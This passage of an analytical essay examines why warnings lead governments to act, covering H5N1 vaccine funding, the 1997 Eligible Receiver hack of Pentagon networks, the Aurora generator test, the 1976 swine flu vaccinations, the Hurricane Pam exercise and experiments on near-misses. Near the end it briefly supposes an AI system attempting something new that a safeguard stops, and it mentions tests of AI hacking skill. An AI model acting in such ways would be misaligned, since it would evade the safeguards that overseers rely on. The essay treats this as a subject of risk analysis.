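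The Trump administration then reversed some of the preparations. On 28 May 2025 HHS cancelled Moderna's awards, worth $766 million, along with the government's right to buy the vaccine in advance. HHS said that mRNA technology remained under-tested and that further investment was not justified. The same day, Moderna announced that nearly all of the roughly 300 adults in an early trial had developed antibody levels associated with protection. In July CDC ended its emergency response to H5N1 because it had found no new human cases for months. In August HHS began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects at BARDA, worth nearly $500 million.

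HHS still supported flu vaccines. In May it had announced a $500 million programme to develop a universal one from whole, inactivated viruses, and it kept its existing stockpile. The factories that BARDA had helped to build also remained. But most flu vaccine was still grown in eggs, a dependence that Bush's largest budget item was meant to end, and H5N1 kills the hens that lay them. An mRNA vaccine needs no eggs, and manufacturers can redesign it within weeks once they know the pandemic strain.

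In December 2025 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund set up after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, took over part of the cost by agreeing to pay Moderna up to $54 million for a final-stage trial of the vaccine. In return, Moderna agreed that in a pandemic it would reserve a fifth of its output for poorer countries at affordable prices. Indonesia had demanded something similar nearly twenty years earlier.

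## The Eligible Receiver cyber exercise of 1997

In June 1997, about 25 officials of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect American ones, broke into the Pentagon's computer networks in an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. The planners had set aside two weeks for the exercise, but it was over in four days. This kind of trial was not possible for the bird-flu plans, because nobody could stage a pandemic.

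The evidence consists of briefing slides and memos that the Pentagon has since declassified, and participants' recollections from years later. Those recollections conflict on points that affect how much credit the exercise deserves.

### An attack on the Pentagon's networks

Eligible Receiver was a series of exercises that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American military officer, used to test how the armed forces would handle a crisis. The 1997 exercise was the first large one to involve an attack on information systems, according to *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a set of declassified Joint Chiefs of Staff slides. The first phase simulated an attack on the power supplies and emergency telephone lines of eight American cities and Oahu, based on assessments of real weaknesses. In the second phase, an NSA team broke into actual military computers, disrupted email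 and telephones, and changed data.

Martelle's *Eligible Receiver 97* (2018), an analysis for the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, identified a third phase of the exercise in newly released papers. While the NSA team played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba, other role-players hijacked a ship, and the script included hostage-taking at satellite tracking stations.

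The journalist Fred Kaplan wrote the fullest narrative, though much of its detail appears to come from participants' memories. In *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military*, Kaplan (2016) reports that on the first day the team got into the National Military Command Center, which would transmit the president's orders in a war, and that most of the officers running its computers did not notice. He writes that only one person in the whole department responded effectively, a Marine in the Pacific who disconnected his server on his own initiative. He also reports that the team came across real intruders, with French internet addresses, already inside the networks.

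The attackers succeeded mainly because staff were careless and administrators had left known faults unrepaired. *What Is a Cyber Warrior?* (2021), a history of American military cyber expertise, adds that the monitoring equipment worked well but reports of the intrusions arrived two weeks late. The attackers did little damage. The general who later commanded the Pentagon's network defences recalled that the team was under orders to do no harm, but Kaplan says that it deleted some files and wiped some hard drives.

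### Why earlier warnings had failed

Similar demonstrations took place in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when American intelligence agencies sent "tiger teams" to break into the best computer systems of the day. The teams always succeeded. The U.S. military's Cyber Command begins its own history with the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into a military computer. The film alarmed President Reagan, who asked the Pentagon whether such a break-in could happen, and the Pentagon replied that something similar already had. Warner notes in *US Cyber Command's First Decade* that the Defense Science Board and congressional auditors both warned of the danger in 1996.

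Lieutenant General Kenneth Minihan had commanded an Air Force centre in Texas whose technicians kept detecting intrusions into military networks, and he had spent years trying to get senior officers to listen. When he became director of the NSA in February 1996, he proposed that the next Eligible Receiver exercise include a real attack. It took him a year to get permission, partly because the Pentagon's lawyers needed convincing that the NSA could legally hack the military.

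Unlike the earlier demonstrations, his targeted the networks that senior commanders themselves relied on. It also came without warning, so the defenders could not prepare. The lawyers' one condition was that the team use only commercially available equipment and software. They presumably wanted to protect the agency's secret tools, but the condition also answered the objection that only the NSA could have done it. Minihan told the Senate in *Vulnerabilities of the National Information Infrastructure* (1998) that a moderately sophisticated enemy could do considerable damage with fewer than thirty people and very little money.

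Minihan also had an interest in the result. Shortly before the exercise he had asked John Hamre, the Pentagon's budget chief, for more money for information warfare. Hamre distrusted the NSA and had been trying to cut its budget, and according to Kaplan he replied, "Ken, you're giving me a headache." Hamre became deputy secretary of defence at the end of July, and the briefing on the exercise changed his mind. Hamre had reason to suspect Minihan's motives, but the head of the NSA team had brought recordings and photographs that proved the intrusions.

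### Solar Sunrise and the task force

The exercise exposed a problem that nobody in the Pentagon was responsible for solving. Brigadier General John Campbell led the Joint Staff division that drew up the recommendations, which were addressed to offices across the department. No single office could carry them out. General Peter Pace, the director of operations, cut the meeting short and told the briefers to work out who should lead. By November 1997 officers from the four services were considering several arrangements, but no service wanted an outside agency telling it how to run its networks.

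On 3 February 1998 Air Force monitors noticed an intrusion at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington. Investigators soon found others at bases across the country and in the Pacific. The United States was sending forces to the Persian Gulf in a dispute with Iraq over weapons inspections, and the intruders had passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, one of the few gateways to Iraq. The Pentagon feared that Iraq was behind the intrusions. Three weeks later the FBI served warrants on two 16-year-old boys in California, who had help from a teenager in Israel.

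George Tenet, the director of the CIA, testified that the intruders reached no classified systems but did get into the logistics and accounting systems the military needs to move its forces (quoted in National Security Archive, 2023). The episode, code-named Solar Sunrise, therefore did little harm, and part of the alarm came from a mistake about who was responsible. Finding the boys did little to reassure officials. The Joint Chiefs' slides include the question of what "determined and sophisticated attackers" could do if teenagers could do this.

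It is hard to separate the effects of the exercise from those of the intrusions, because the sources disagree about the date of a key meeting. Hamre asked a room of about 30 people who was in charge of defending the networks, and nobody could say. Kaplan places this at the briefing on the exercise, but *What Is a Cyber Warrior?* places it after Solar Sunrise. Campbell told the story in the Atlantic Council's *Lessons From Our Cyber Past* (2012), a transcript of a public discussion, but his memory is unreliable on dates. He also recalled that Hamre had authorised the exercise as deputy secretary, a post Hamre did not yet hold. Campbell said that somebody had asked the same question at a series of meetings over the years, so both versions may be right.

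The order of events is better evidence. Officers were already choosing between arrangements three months before Solar Sunrise, so the exercise must have started the search. But eight months after the exercise they had still not decided. By May 1998 they had narrowed the choice to two. Route Fifty's *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic* (1999) reports Campbell as saying that the new unit grew out of the exercise and that Solar Sunrise reinforced the lesson. His account seems about right, though the services could probably have delayed much longer without the intrusions.

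The Joint Task Force–Computer Network Defense received its charter in December 1998, with Campbell in command. It started with 23 posts besides his own. The Navy objected to the task force's automatic authority over forces under cyber attack, and to a draft charter that gave both top jobs to the Air Force, according to the National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force* (2019). Campbell had wanted full operational control over the services' network units but got a weaker form of authority, which he said depended on "the consent of the governed".

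Eligible Receiver had shown that the military was bad at both preventing intrusions and responding to them, but the new unit dealt only with responding. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's shared networks, wanted the task force to do both jobs, but the services strongly resisted giving it any preventive role. The task force's head of operations said in October 1999, "We don't fix computers." A separate programme, launched in January 1998 to coordinate security across the Defense Department, had approval for at least 30 staff but by 2001 had never had more than 16. The agency did impose one firm requirement, that administrators acknowledge its security alerts and report whether they had complied.

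The task force lasted. When it took on offensive operations in April 2001, the Pentagon planned to expand its staff to 145, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Its second commander, Major General James Bryan, recalled that it contained the Code Red virus within a couple of hours that year. He thought the damage would otherwise have been devastating, though this can't be verified. The task force's successors became part of Cyber Command in 2010. By then, a real breach had also strengthened the NSA's case for putting attack and defence under its own director. In October 2008 the NSA, rather than the task force's successor, had discovered the first known intrusion into classified military networks. Most officials have since forgotten Solar Sunrise. The National Security Archive's *SOLAR SUNRISE After 25 Years* reports that a search of official websites found only a couple of dozen documents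 that mentioned it.

### The directive on critical infrastructure

In May 1998 President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, which set a five-year goal of protecting the systems essential to the economy and government. It formally established a National Infrastructure Protection Center at the FBI to warn of attacks and coordinate investigations. The government set aside more than $500 million to improve computer security, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Theory, Reality, U.S. Open to Cyber-Attack*.

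The exercise contributed less to the directive than to the task force. A presidential commission on critical infrastructure had been working since 1996 and reported in autumn 1997. The briefing its members received on Eligible Receiver may have made their report more urgent, but they would have written one anyway. The FBI centre's first director recalled that the centre was already operating during Solar Sunrise in February 1998, so the directive confirmed an existing arrangement.

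The demonstration also provided less evidence about civilian systems, because nobody had attacked any. The attacks on power, telephones and oil pipelines were simulated, and showed only that experts thought such attacks were possible. But the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scurries to Erect Cyber-Defenses* (1999) reported that NSA hackers had proved they could easily disable these systems across the country.

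Private companies owned most of the infrastructure. Captain William Gravell, who promoted network defence for the Joint Staff in the mid-1990s, recalled that talk of "warfare" put off their lawyers and shareholders, and sometimes stopped firms from cooperating at all. By 1995 his Information Warfare Division had become the Information Assurance Division. The directive relied on partnership with companies, and the government promised to set an example.

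### The Aurora test

In March 2007 researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory, working for the Department of Homeland Security, destroyed an electricity generator with an experimental cyber attack code-named Aurora. The test was more vivid than Eligible Receiver because a machine visibly broke. Someone leaked a video of it, and CNN reported it that autumn.

Utilities had heard about the test months earlier, through a private Homeland Security briefing and an advisory from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the industry's self-regulatory body. At a House hearing in October 2007, published as *To Secure the Electric Grid* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2009), Greg Garcia, a Homeland Security official, called the work on the vulnerability a "great example of collaboration" that had let owners reduce the risk. James Langevin, the Democrat who chaired the hearing,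 believed many owners had not made the repairs and asked federal regulators to investigate.

By the following May he was much angrier. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Implications of Cyber Vulnerabilities on the Resilience and Security* (2008), he said it would be hard to find "a more disorganized, ineffective response" to a national security issue. He blamed Homeland Security for withholding technical details, NERC for misleading his committee, and the industry for half-hearted repairs. Joseph McClelland, head of reliability at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), later told Congress that complying with the advisory was insufficient, according to Defense Daily.

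Joe Weiss, a consultant on industrial control systems, explained in Control Global's *Aurora is real and still not being addressed* that the advisory contained only recommendations, and said very few utilities had acted on them. Weiss made his living from the subject and FERC was asking for more authority at the time, so neither was neutral, but they and Langevin reached the same conclusion from different positions. More than three years after the video appeared, SC Magazine's *NERC requiring power companies to mitigate Aurora flaw* reported that NERC was making protection compulsory.

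The grid had mandatory rules by then, but not because of Aurora. Congress had provided for them in 2005, two years after a blackout across the north-eastern United States, and McClelland (2007) testified that FERC approved the first set in March 2007, the month of the test. The cyber security rules that followed were weak. Langevin complained that the drafts did not require companies to secure their generators, the kind of equipment Aurora had destroyed. FERC could not write better rules itself. Its chairman, Kelliher (2008), explained that the law allowed it only to approve NERC's proposals or send them back, and that companies had until 2010 to comply fully with the first cyber security rules.

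### Whose systems failed

Hamre was responsible for the networks that the NSA had broken into, and he could order people to act. A utility executive who watched the Aurora video saw someone else's generator fail in a laboratory. The researchers had installed it as a utility would, but the executive could still believe that the company's own equipment was different. A demonstration may therefore work best on people whose own systems fail. This is also a difficulty for tests of AI hacking skills, such as those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, when the vulnerable software belongs to others.

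The best evidence for this idea comes from the US Pacific Command in Hawaii, which was hit hardest in the 1997 attack. Bryan took over its communications soon afterwards, and the commander told him to work out what to do. Bryan set up an operations centre and within a few weeks could see the state of the command's networks, which nobody there could do before. But this is his own account of his success, and he remembered that the command's operations staff took no interest at first. Campbell thought Pacific Command was one of the few commands willing to take part in the exercise, so it may have been more receptive than the others from the start.

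Public ownership alone does not explain the difference. In 2008, congressional auditors found computer security seriously deficient at the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority, the country's largest public power company. The authority had not followed the federal security rules that already applied to it.

The more important difference is probably whether the same people see the failure, answer for it and can order the repair. Hamre was in that position at the Pentagon, but most officers below him were not, since the Navy alone had 28 commands running their own computer systems. Nobody in the electricity industry was. Homeland Security ran the test, NERC gave the advice, FERC reviewed the rules, and the companies had to pay for the repairs, although their customers would bear much of the cost of a blackout. The military was also readier to believe in the threat, because planning for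 enemy attacks is its job.

Utilities also had a legitimate reason for caution, because new protective equipment might itself interrupt the power supply. The Defense Department, which needs electricity at its bases, supported two utilities in installing the equipment to show it was safe, according to Control Global's *Why has Aurora become so political*.

Secrecy made it harder for anyone outside government to learn from either demonstration. Michael Sare, the Navy captain who led the NSA team in 1997, and Keith Abernethy, its targeting officer, wanted to use Eligible Receiver to teach the public about computer security and campaigned for years to have the records declassified. More than two decades after the exercise, the Pentagon had released only some of them, many with passages blacked out.

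## The 1976 swine flu vaccinations and the 2004 Hurricane Pam exercise

Governments acted after the comet, the Y2K warnings, the bird flu cases and the attack on the Pentagon's networks. Comparing only cases like these is a poor way to learn why some warnings work, because the features they share, such as a vivid event or a determined official, may be just as common among warnings that came to nothing or led to harm. Social scientists call this mistake selecting on the outcome.

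The 1976 swine flu vaccinations prepared for a pandemic that never came, while the 2004 Hurricane Pam exercise began a plan that was still unfinished when Katrina struck 13 months later.

### One death at Fort Dix

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training base in New Jersey, fell ill with respiratory infections. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Most of the samples that the state sent to CDC contained that winter's ordinary flu strain, but on 12 February CDC's laboratory identified swine flu in four of them, including the dead man's. The fullest account of what followed is *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978). Joseph Califano, the next administration's health secretary, had asked Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, to draw lessons from the affair.

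Scientists believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic. That virus had largely disappeared from people after the 1920s, so hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it. Many experts also thought a pandemic was due. Edwin Kilbourne, a highly respected American flu specialist, had just argued in the *New York Times* that pandemics came every eleven years, citing those of 1946, 1957 and 1968.

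Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, but nobody found it spreading elsewhere in New Jersey, at other Army camps or abroad. On 10 March CDC's advisory committee on immunisation met to consider the evidence, which amounted to 13 sick men and one death. Most members later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 per cent, though Kilbourne thought one very likely. The members did not compare these estimates at the meeting. They agreed that they could not rule a pandemic out, and that for once scientists had found a new strain early enough to make a vaccine before winter.

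Manufacturers needed an order quickly. They had just finished the doses for the coming winter and would normally have slaughtered the roosters that fertilised their eggs, after which they could not have resumed production for several months. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the committee, asked at what point officials would stockpile the vaccine instead of injecting it. He was a mild man, and David Sencer, the CDC director, who was chairing the meeting, did not take up the question. Sencer's staff had rejected a stockpile the day before because the vaccine took two weeks to produce immunity, and they thought air travellers would spread the virus across the country before clinics could catch up.

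Sencer then wrote a memorandum asking the government to buy vaccine for everyone and to plan, carry out and monitor the vaccinations, at a cost of $134 million. He presented this as a single "go or no go" decision that the government had to make within two weeks. The committee's estimate of 2 to 20 per cent had become a "strong possibility", and the warning grew stronger as it moved up the government. On 15 March David Mathews, the health secretary, told the budget director that the virus was projected to "kill one million Americans in 1976".

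Budget officials distrusted Sencer but had little with which to counter his memorandum. One of President Gerald Ford's advisers remembered it as "a gun to our head" because it would leak if they rejected it. Ford asked to hear from scientists first. On 24 March he met a group that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed rival polio vaccines, and asked for a show of hands. Everyone supported the programme. He offered to see any doubters privately, but none came. One of those present later regretted keeping quiet. That afternoon Ford announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States". He signed the appropriation on 15 April.

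### From the announcement to the suspension

The programme almost failed that summer because insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers against lawsuits. About 100 million doses sat in vats while Congress argued about who should pay any claims. On 19 July Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, whether anything had changed since March. Cooper replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists thought the odds were falling each week that no new cases appeared, but officials had no earlier estimate to revise downward. Ford decided to continue the programme.

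A second false alarm saved the programme. In early August a severe respiratory illness, later named Legionnaires' disease, killed several men who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia, and for four days investigators suspected swine flu. The CDC announced on 5 August that its tests had ruled this out, but by then Congress was considering a bill that would let people file claims over the vaccine against the federal government instead of the manufacturers. Some members also feared being blamed if a real outbreak followed. Ford signed the bill on 12 August. The PREP Act of 2005 also addressed vaccine liability.

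Vaccination began on 1 October. On 11 October three elderly people with heart conditions died soon after getting their shots at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended vaccination. Investigators found no link between the shots and the deaths. As a CDC official pointed out, 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans in their early seventies died on any given day, so some were bound to die shortly after a flu shot. Neustadt and Fineberg criticise CDC for not explaining this beforehand. Its staff had expected such deaths but worried that a warning would discourage people from getting vaccinated.

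In late November doctors in Minnesota reported that several vaccinated patients had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal form of paralysis. A survey of neurologists in eleven states suggested that the vaccine increased the risk, and on 16 December officials suspended the programme. Neustadt and Fineberg count more than 40 million civilians vaccinated by then, excluding several million people covered by military and veterans' programmes. The officials who ran the programme put the figure at 45 million.

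By January, CDC's data showed that the syndrome was about eleven times as common among vaccinated people as among others. Vaccination carried a risk of about 1 in 105,000 of developing the syndrome and about 1 in 2 million of dying from it, or roughly 400 extra cases and 20 deaths among the 45 million people vaccinated. The only case of swine flu that autumn with no clear link to pigs was in Concordia, Missouri.

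### Making a vaccine and deciding to use it

Neustadt and Fineberg trace much of the trouble to Sencer's decision to combine the choice to buy vaccine with the choice to inject it. Only the order for vaccine had to meet the egg deadline. Officials could have decided whether to inject it months later, with doses in hand and more evidence. Neustadt and Fineberg argue that the government should have bought the vaccine and planned its distribution, then waited for a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

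Nobody had agreed on what evidence would justify a change of plan. Neustadt and Fineberg thought every adviser should have had to answer Alexander's question, and that experts should give their estimates as numbers. If one expert says 2 per cent and another says 20, each has to explain why. Doctors resisted this because they thought putting a figure on a guess was unscientific. Cooper usually refused to give a probability, though he once offered "one to 99".

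Neustadt and Fineberg also found that the participants had their own reasons to want the programme. Kilbourne had a theory to defend and wanted to promote preventive medicine. Reuel Stallones, a public health dean on the committee, hoped to raise the standing of epidemiology. Cooper wanted parents and voluntary groups to take more interest in vaccination. In Kingdon's terms, these participants were policy entrepreneurs. Neustadt and Fineberg rejected many journalists' preferred explanation, that Ford was trying to win an election, because his aides had warned him that the programme could only hurt him politically.

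Stallones set out the committee's logic as a grid with four outcomes. In the grid, public health suffers avoidable harm only if a pandemic comes and there is no programme. The grid leaves out any harm from vaccinating people when no pandemic comes, as happened in 1976.

### The case for the officials

Sencer and J. Donald Millar, who planned the programme at CDC, defended it thirty years later in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), arguing that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to do too little. The programme cost $137 million, less than $500 million in 2006 prices, whereas a pandemic could have cost vastly more. The absence of cases that spring gave little reassurance, because in 1918 an outbreak at an Army base in April had not led to widespread illness until late summer. They also note that the armed forces had used a vaccine against a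 similar virus for years without any documented ill effects.

Their account is not neutral, because Califano removed Sencer from his post in February 1977. They say that CDC played down the comparison with 1918 and that a staff member in the health department brought it up. But Sencer's own memorandum lists the link to the 1918 virus as its second fact, along with that pandemic's death toll. They also concede that the decision to start vaccinating based on the evidence from Fort Dix deserves "serious question and debate".

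A rough calculation supports the March decision to vaccinate. If all 213 million Americans had been vaccinated, about 107 would have died of Guillain–Barré syndrome. At a 2 per cent chance of a pandemic, the lowest of the committee's usual estimates, vaccination would on average prevent more deaths than it caused if it could prevent about 5,300 deaths in a pandemic. That is roughly 1 per cent of the American deaths in 1918. Suppose that by December, after ten months without an outbreak, the chance had fallen to 1 in 5,000 (an invented figure). Vaccination would then have had to prevent more than 500,000 deaths in a pandemic to be worthwhile. The programme needed a date for review because the case for it could weaken this much between March and December.

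The calculation also compares vaccinating everyone only with doing nothing, and stockpiling the vaccine was a better alternative. The value of a stockpile depends on how quickly the country could have used it. Some state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and carried out vaccinations within two months of a new outbreak. That may be optimistic, because the 1976 programme reached only about a fifth of the population in ten weeks, though more people would presumably have come forward during a deadly outbreak. In the 2009 pandemic, about six months passed between the identification of the virus and the peak of the autumn wave, which would have been long enough to use stored vaccine. A virus that reappeared in December would have left much less time. Buying the vaccine was reasonable given what officials knew. Committing in March to inject it was harder to defend,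 mainly because it left Ford without a good occasion to change his mind.

### What the false alarm cost

The money spent on the false alarm was a minor loss compared with the harm to vaccinated people. CDC also lost credibility. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that CDC had been almost the last federal agency that journalists trusted without reservation, and that it had now "lost its innocence".

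It is less clear how the programme affected the general public. In 1978 Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect was small and possibly positive, since millions of people may have heard of flu shots for the first time. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak*, however, quotes the view that the events "triggered an enduring public backlash against flu vaccination". Neither view is based on a measured comparison of vaccination rates before and after 1976. *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic* (Gerwin, 2012) found that in 2009 government statements about the H1N1 vaccine, media reports and public beliefs still didn't match, even though officials had paid careful attention to Neustadt and Fineberg's lessons.

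The programme had some benefits. CDC developed a better system for monitoring side effects and used it to detect the risk of Guillain–Barré syndrome. In February 1978 the Carter administration asked Congress for $15 million to start a permanent flu vaccination programme for elderly and chronically ill people. The proposal was close to a cheaper option that Sencer had rejected two years earlier.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond to it. The asteroid searches that gained support from the false alarm over 1997 XF11 could not hurt anyone, and unnecessary Y2K repairs mostly wasted money. A vaccine given to tens of millions of healthy people can injure some of them even if it is very safe, and vaccinations can't be reversed.

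### Hurricane Pam

New Orleans lies largely below sea level and depends on levees. In 1998 Hurricane Georges narrowly missed the city, and Louisiana's emergency planners realised they were not ready for the aftermath of a direct hit. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), the record of a hearing held after Katrina, describes what they did next. The state asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for help with a catastrophe plan in August 2000 and again a year later. FEMA hired a contractor in August 2001, but the attacks of 11 September delayed the work, and in January 2002 it told the state that there was no more money. In November 2003 a representative of the president's homeland security advisory council was astonished to learn that no such plan existed. FEMA found the money in March 2004.

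The exercise took place in Baton Rouge from 16 to 23 July 2004. About 300 officials from parishes (Louisiana's counties), the state, federal agencies and voluntary organisations worked through the effects of Pam, an imaginary slow-moving hurricane with winds of 120 miles per hour and 20 inches of rain. In the scenario, water flowed over the levees and flooded New Orleans to a depth of 10 to 20 feet. The organisers had consulted local emergency managers about the projected damage so that participants would not spend the week disputing the numbers.

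The contractor that ran the exercise, Innovative Emergency Management, later compared its projections with what happened. The figures below come from *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), a written statement to the Senate hearing by the company's president, Madhu Beriwal.

| Effect | Pam's projection | Katrina, as known in January 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Left the area before the storm | 36 per cent | 80 to 90 per cent |
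| People displaced | 1.1 million | About 1 million |
| Lost electricity | 786,359 | 881,400 |
| Buildings destroyed | 233,986 | 250,000 homes |
| Debris | 12.5 million tons | 22 million tons |
| Hospitals | 15 per cent affected in 13 parishes | All affected in New Orleans |
| Deaths in Louisiana | 61,290 | 1,100 known, over 3,000 people missing |

The projections were good on the whole, though Beriwal had an interest in showing that. *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004), FEMA's press release at the time, put the number of buildings destroyed at 500,000 to 600,000, which was much less accurate. The projected death toll was far too high. It was based on about 1.2 million people staying and roughly one in twenty of them dying. The same death rate among those who stayed for Katrina would have produced 9,500 to 19,000 deaths, so the larger evacuation explains most of the gap but not all of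 it. Katrina also passed about 15 miles east of the city, whereas Pam struck it directly.

There was no catastrophe plan to test, so the organisers wanted the exercise to start one. Participants drafted sections on rescue, shelter, medical care, debris and schooling for displaced children. Responders used some of this work during Hurricane Katrina. Rescuers followed the exercise's "lily-pad" method, taking people from rooftops to the nearest dry ground and leaving others to move them on. Officials also set up medical staging areas at two universities that the draft had named. Jesse St. Amant, who ran emergency preparedness in Plaquemines Parish, south-east of the city, called Pam a success because local officials used its lessons in their own evacuations. A federal official guessed that responders used almost 75 per cent of the draft to some degree.

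### Why the plan was unfinished

Senators judged the exercise by what it had failed to prevent. Susan Collins, the Republican who chaired the committee, said a better name for Pam would have been Cassandra, the prophet whom nobody believed. But FEMA's staff did believe the projections. Joseph Lieberman, the committee's senior Democrat, said they had warned in a briefing two days before landfall that Katrina's effects would exceed those in the exercise. By then it was too late to write the missing parts of the plan.

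Much of what was missing had been cut to save money. *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (Government Executive, 2006) reports that states had wanted to simulate an evacuation from a storm that breached the levees, but FEMA reduced the budget and they settled for a less severe storm and no evacuation. Sean Fontenot, who had led planning for the state, hoped for a second large exercise, but FEMA could not fund it. Officials postponed a session planned for September 2004 and held a smaller workshop that November. Another followed in July 2005, and a last one, on medical care, ended on 24 August, five days before Katrina struck.

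The Hurricane Pam planners had put off several subjects for later workshops, including communications, security, feeding people, and command and control. After Hurricane Katrina, St. Amant's satellite phones did not work, and three weeks later some people were amazed to hear that he was alive. A finished chapter on communications might have helped him, but it is impossible to know how much.

Nobody with the power to finish the plan had taken responsibility for it. Mark Wallace, who had helped to design the exercise, told Senate investigators that poor attendance by senior decision-makers had greatly reduced its value. He thought the director of FEMA, the governor of Louisiana and the mayor of New Orleans could have reached binding agreements if they had taken part. Wayne Fairley of FEMA's regional office disagreed, because he thought the officials who came could pass on what they had learned.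 Wallace was probably right. The plan was supposed to connect the parish, state and national plans, so each government could reasonably regard it as someone else's job. Unlike Hamre after Eligible Receiver, the officials in Baton Rouge could only write recommendations and hope for another workshop.

Time was also short. Beriwal estimated that writing a plan, training people to use it and testing it normally takes two and a half to four and a half years, but Katrina came 13 months after the exercise. Even with full funding from July 2004, the plan might not have been ready. There would have been enough time if work had begun when Louisiana first asked for help, five years before the storm. No version of the plan would have kept the water out, because the exercise was mostly about rescuing and sheltering people after a flood and did not cover strengthening the levees.

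Sencer ran an agency that could carry out his proposal, he could get a memorandum to the president, and he had a deadline that frightened people into deciding. The planners in Louisiana lacked these advantages. Congress gave him the money within three weeks of Ford's announcement. None of this depended on whether the danger was real. Swine flu received far more money and attention than the hurricane threat, although most of Sencer's advisers thought a pandemic unlikely that winter, while St. Amant and his colleagues regarded a catastrophic hurricane in New Orleans as only a matter of time.

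These two failures are not a random sample either, because people still discuss Fort Dix for the vaccinations that followed and Pam for Katrina. People have little reason to investigate a warning that changed nothing if the danger never arrived, so nobody can say what share of warnings governments ignore. FEMA's contract with Beriwal's company also covered planning for a catastrophe in the New Madrid seismic zone, an earthquake region in the central United States. No great earthquake has struck there since, so nobody has been able to compare that work with a real disaster.

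## Experiments on near-misses and the "fire alarm" argument

After Hurricane Georges narrowly missed New Orleans in 1998, Louisiana's emergency planners realised how unprepared they were. A resident could as easily have decided that the city was safe because it had survived another storm. In psychologists' experiments on near-misses like this one, many people feel reassured. People who worry about AI disagree about a related question, which is whether anything short of a catastrophe would persuade companies and governments to act.

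### How people judge a lucky escape

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, of Georgetown University, first studied how people judge a manager who gets lucky. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near-miss or a failure. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), an article for business readers by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, describes the scenario. The manager, short of time, launched an unmanned spacecraft without investigating a possible design flaw or getting a peer review. In the near-miss version, the flaw caused a fault, but the spacecraft could still send its data because the sun happened to be favorably aligned. In the failure version, the alignment was unfavorable and the mission was lost.

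Although all three managers had made the same decisions, the participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and the unlucky manager's ratings differed significantly from both. An organisation that judges its managers this way may promote someone for being lucky, and it has no reason to look for the flaw before the next launch.

Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether a near-miss also makes people take more risks. Participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather, with a 40 per cent chance that its wheels would fail. One group also read a paragraph about earlier near-misses, in which the rover had come through similar conditions unharmed. According to the 2011 article, three-quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13 per cent of the others. The added paragraph therefore multiplied the odds of driving by about twenty.

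Both groups knew that the chance of failure was 40 per cent, so Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. The earlier escapes didn't change participants' estimate of the risk, but made it less frightening. This matters for warning officials with statistics, because two people can accept the same probability and still disagree about whether to act.

### When a near-miss should reassure

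Feeling safer after a near-miss is sometimes reasonable. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that the rover's wheels fail on 40 per cent of such drives or on 5 per cent. Three safe drives in a row would happen 22 per cent of the time at the higher rate (0.6³) and 86 per cent at the lower one (0.95³), so after three safe drives the engineer should think the lower rate about four times as likely. The researchers had told the participants the failure rate, so this reasoning did not justify their feeling safer.

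A near-miss can also be bad news. The risk of a disaster depends on how often something dangerous starts and how often the last safeguard then fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company expects one serious break-in every ten years and thinks its last safeguard fails one time in ten. The yearly risk of disaster is then 1 per cent. In the first year an intruder breaks in and the safeguard holds. If the company gives its earlier beliefs the same weight as a record of one break-in in ten years and one failure in ten attempts, it now has two break-ins in eleven years and one failure in eleven attempts. The yearly risk rises to 2/11 × 1/11, or about 1.7 per cent. The safeguard looks slightly better than before, but the company should be more worried because break-ins now seem more common.

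A town that expects a hurricane every few years learns much less from one more storm, so its residents have better reason to feel reassured when their houses survive. Incidents in which an AI system does something new are closer to the company's case. If experts had doubted that a system would ever attempt such a thing, most of what they learn comes from the attempt itself, even if a safeguard stopped it.

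### "It did not happen" and "it almost happened"

The effect also appears in decisions about hurricanes. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that people who had read about earlier near-misses were less likely to buy flood insurance and less willing to evacuate before a hurricane. The effect remained strong when the researchers varied the stated probability of damage. The participants included both members of the public and professionals in risk and natural disasters, and according to a press release on Newswise, the experts behaved in the same way as everyone else. Knowing about risk doesn't seem to protect people from this mistake, so there is no reason to assume that government specialists are immune.

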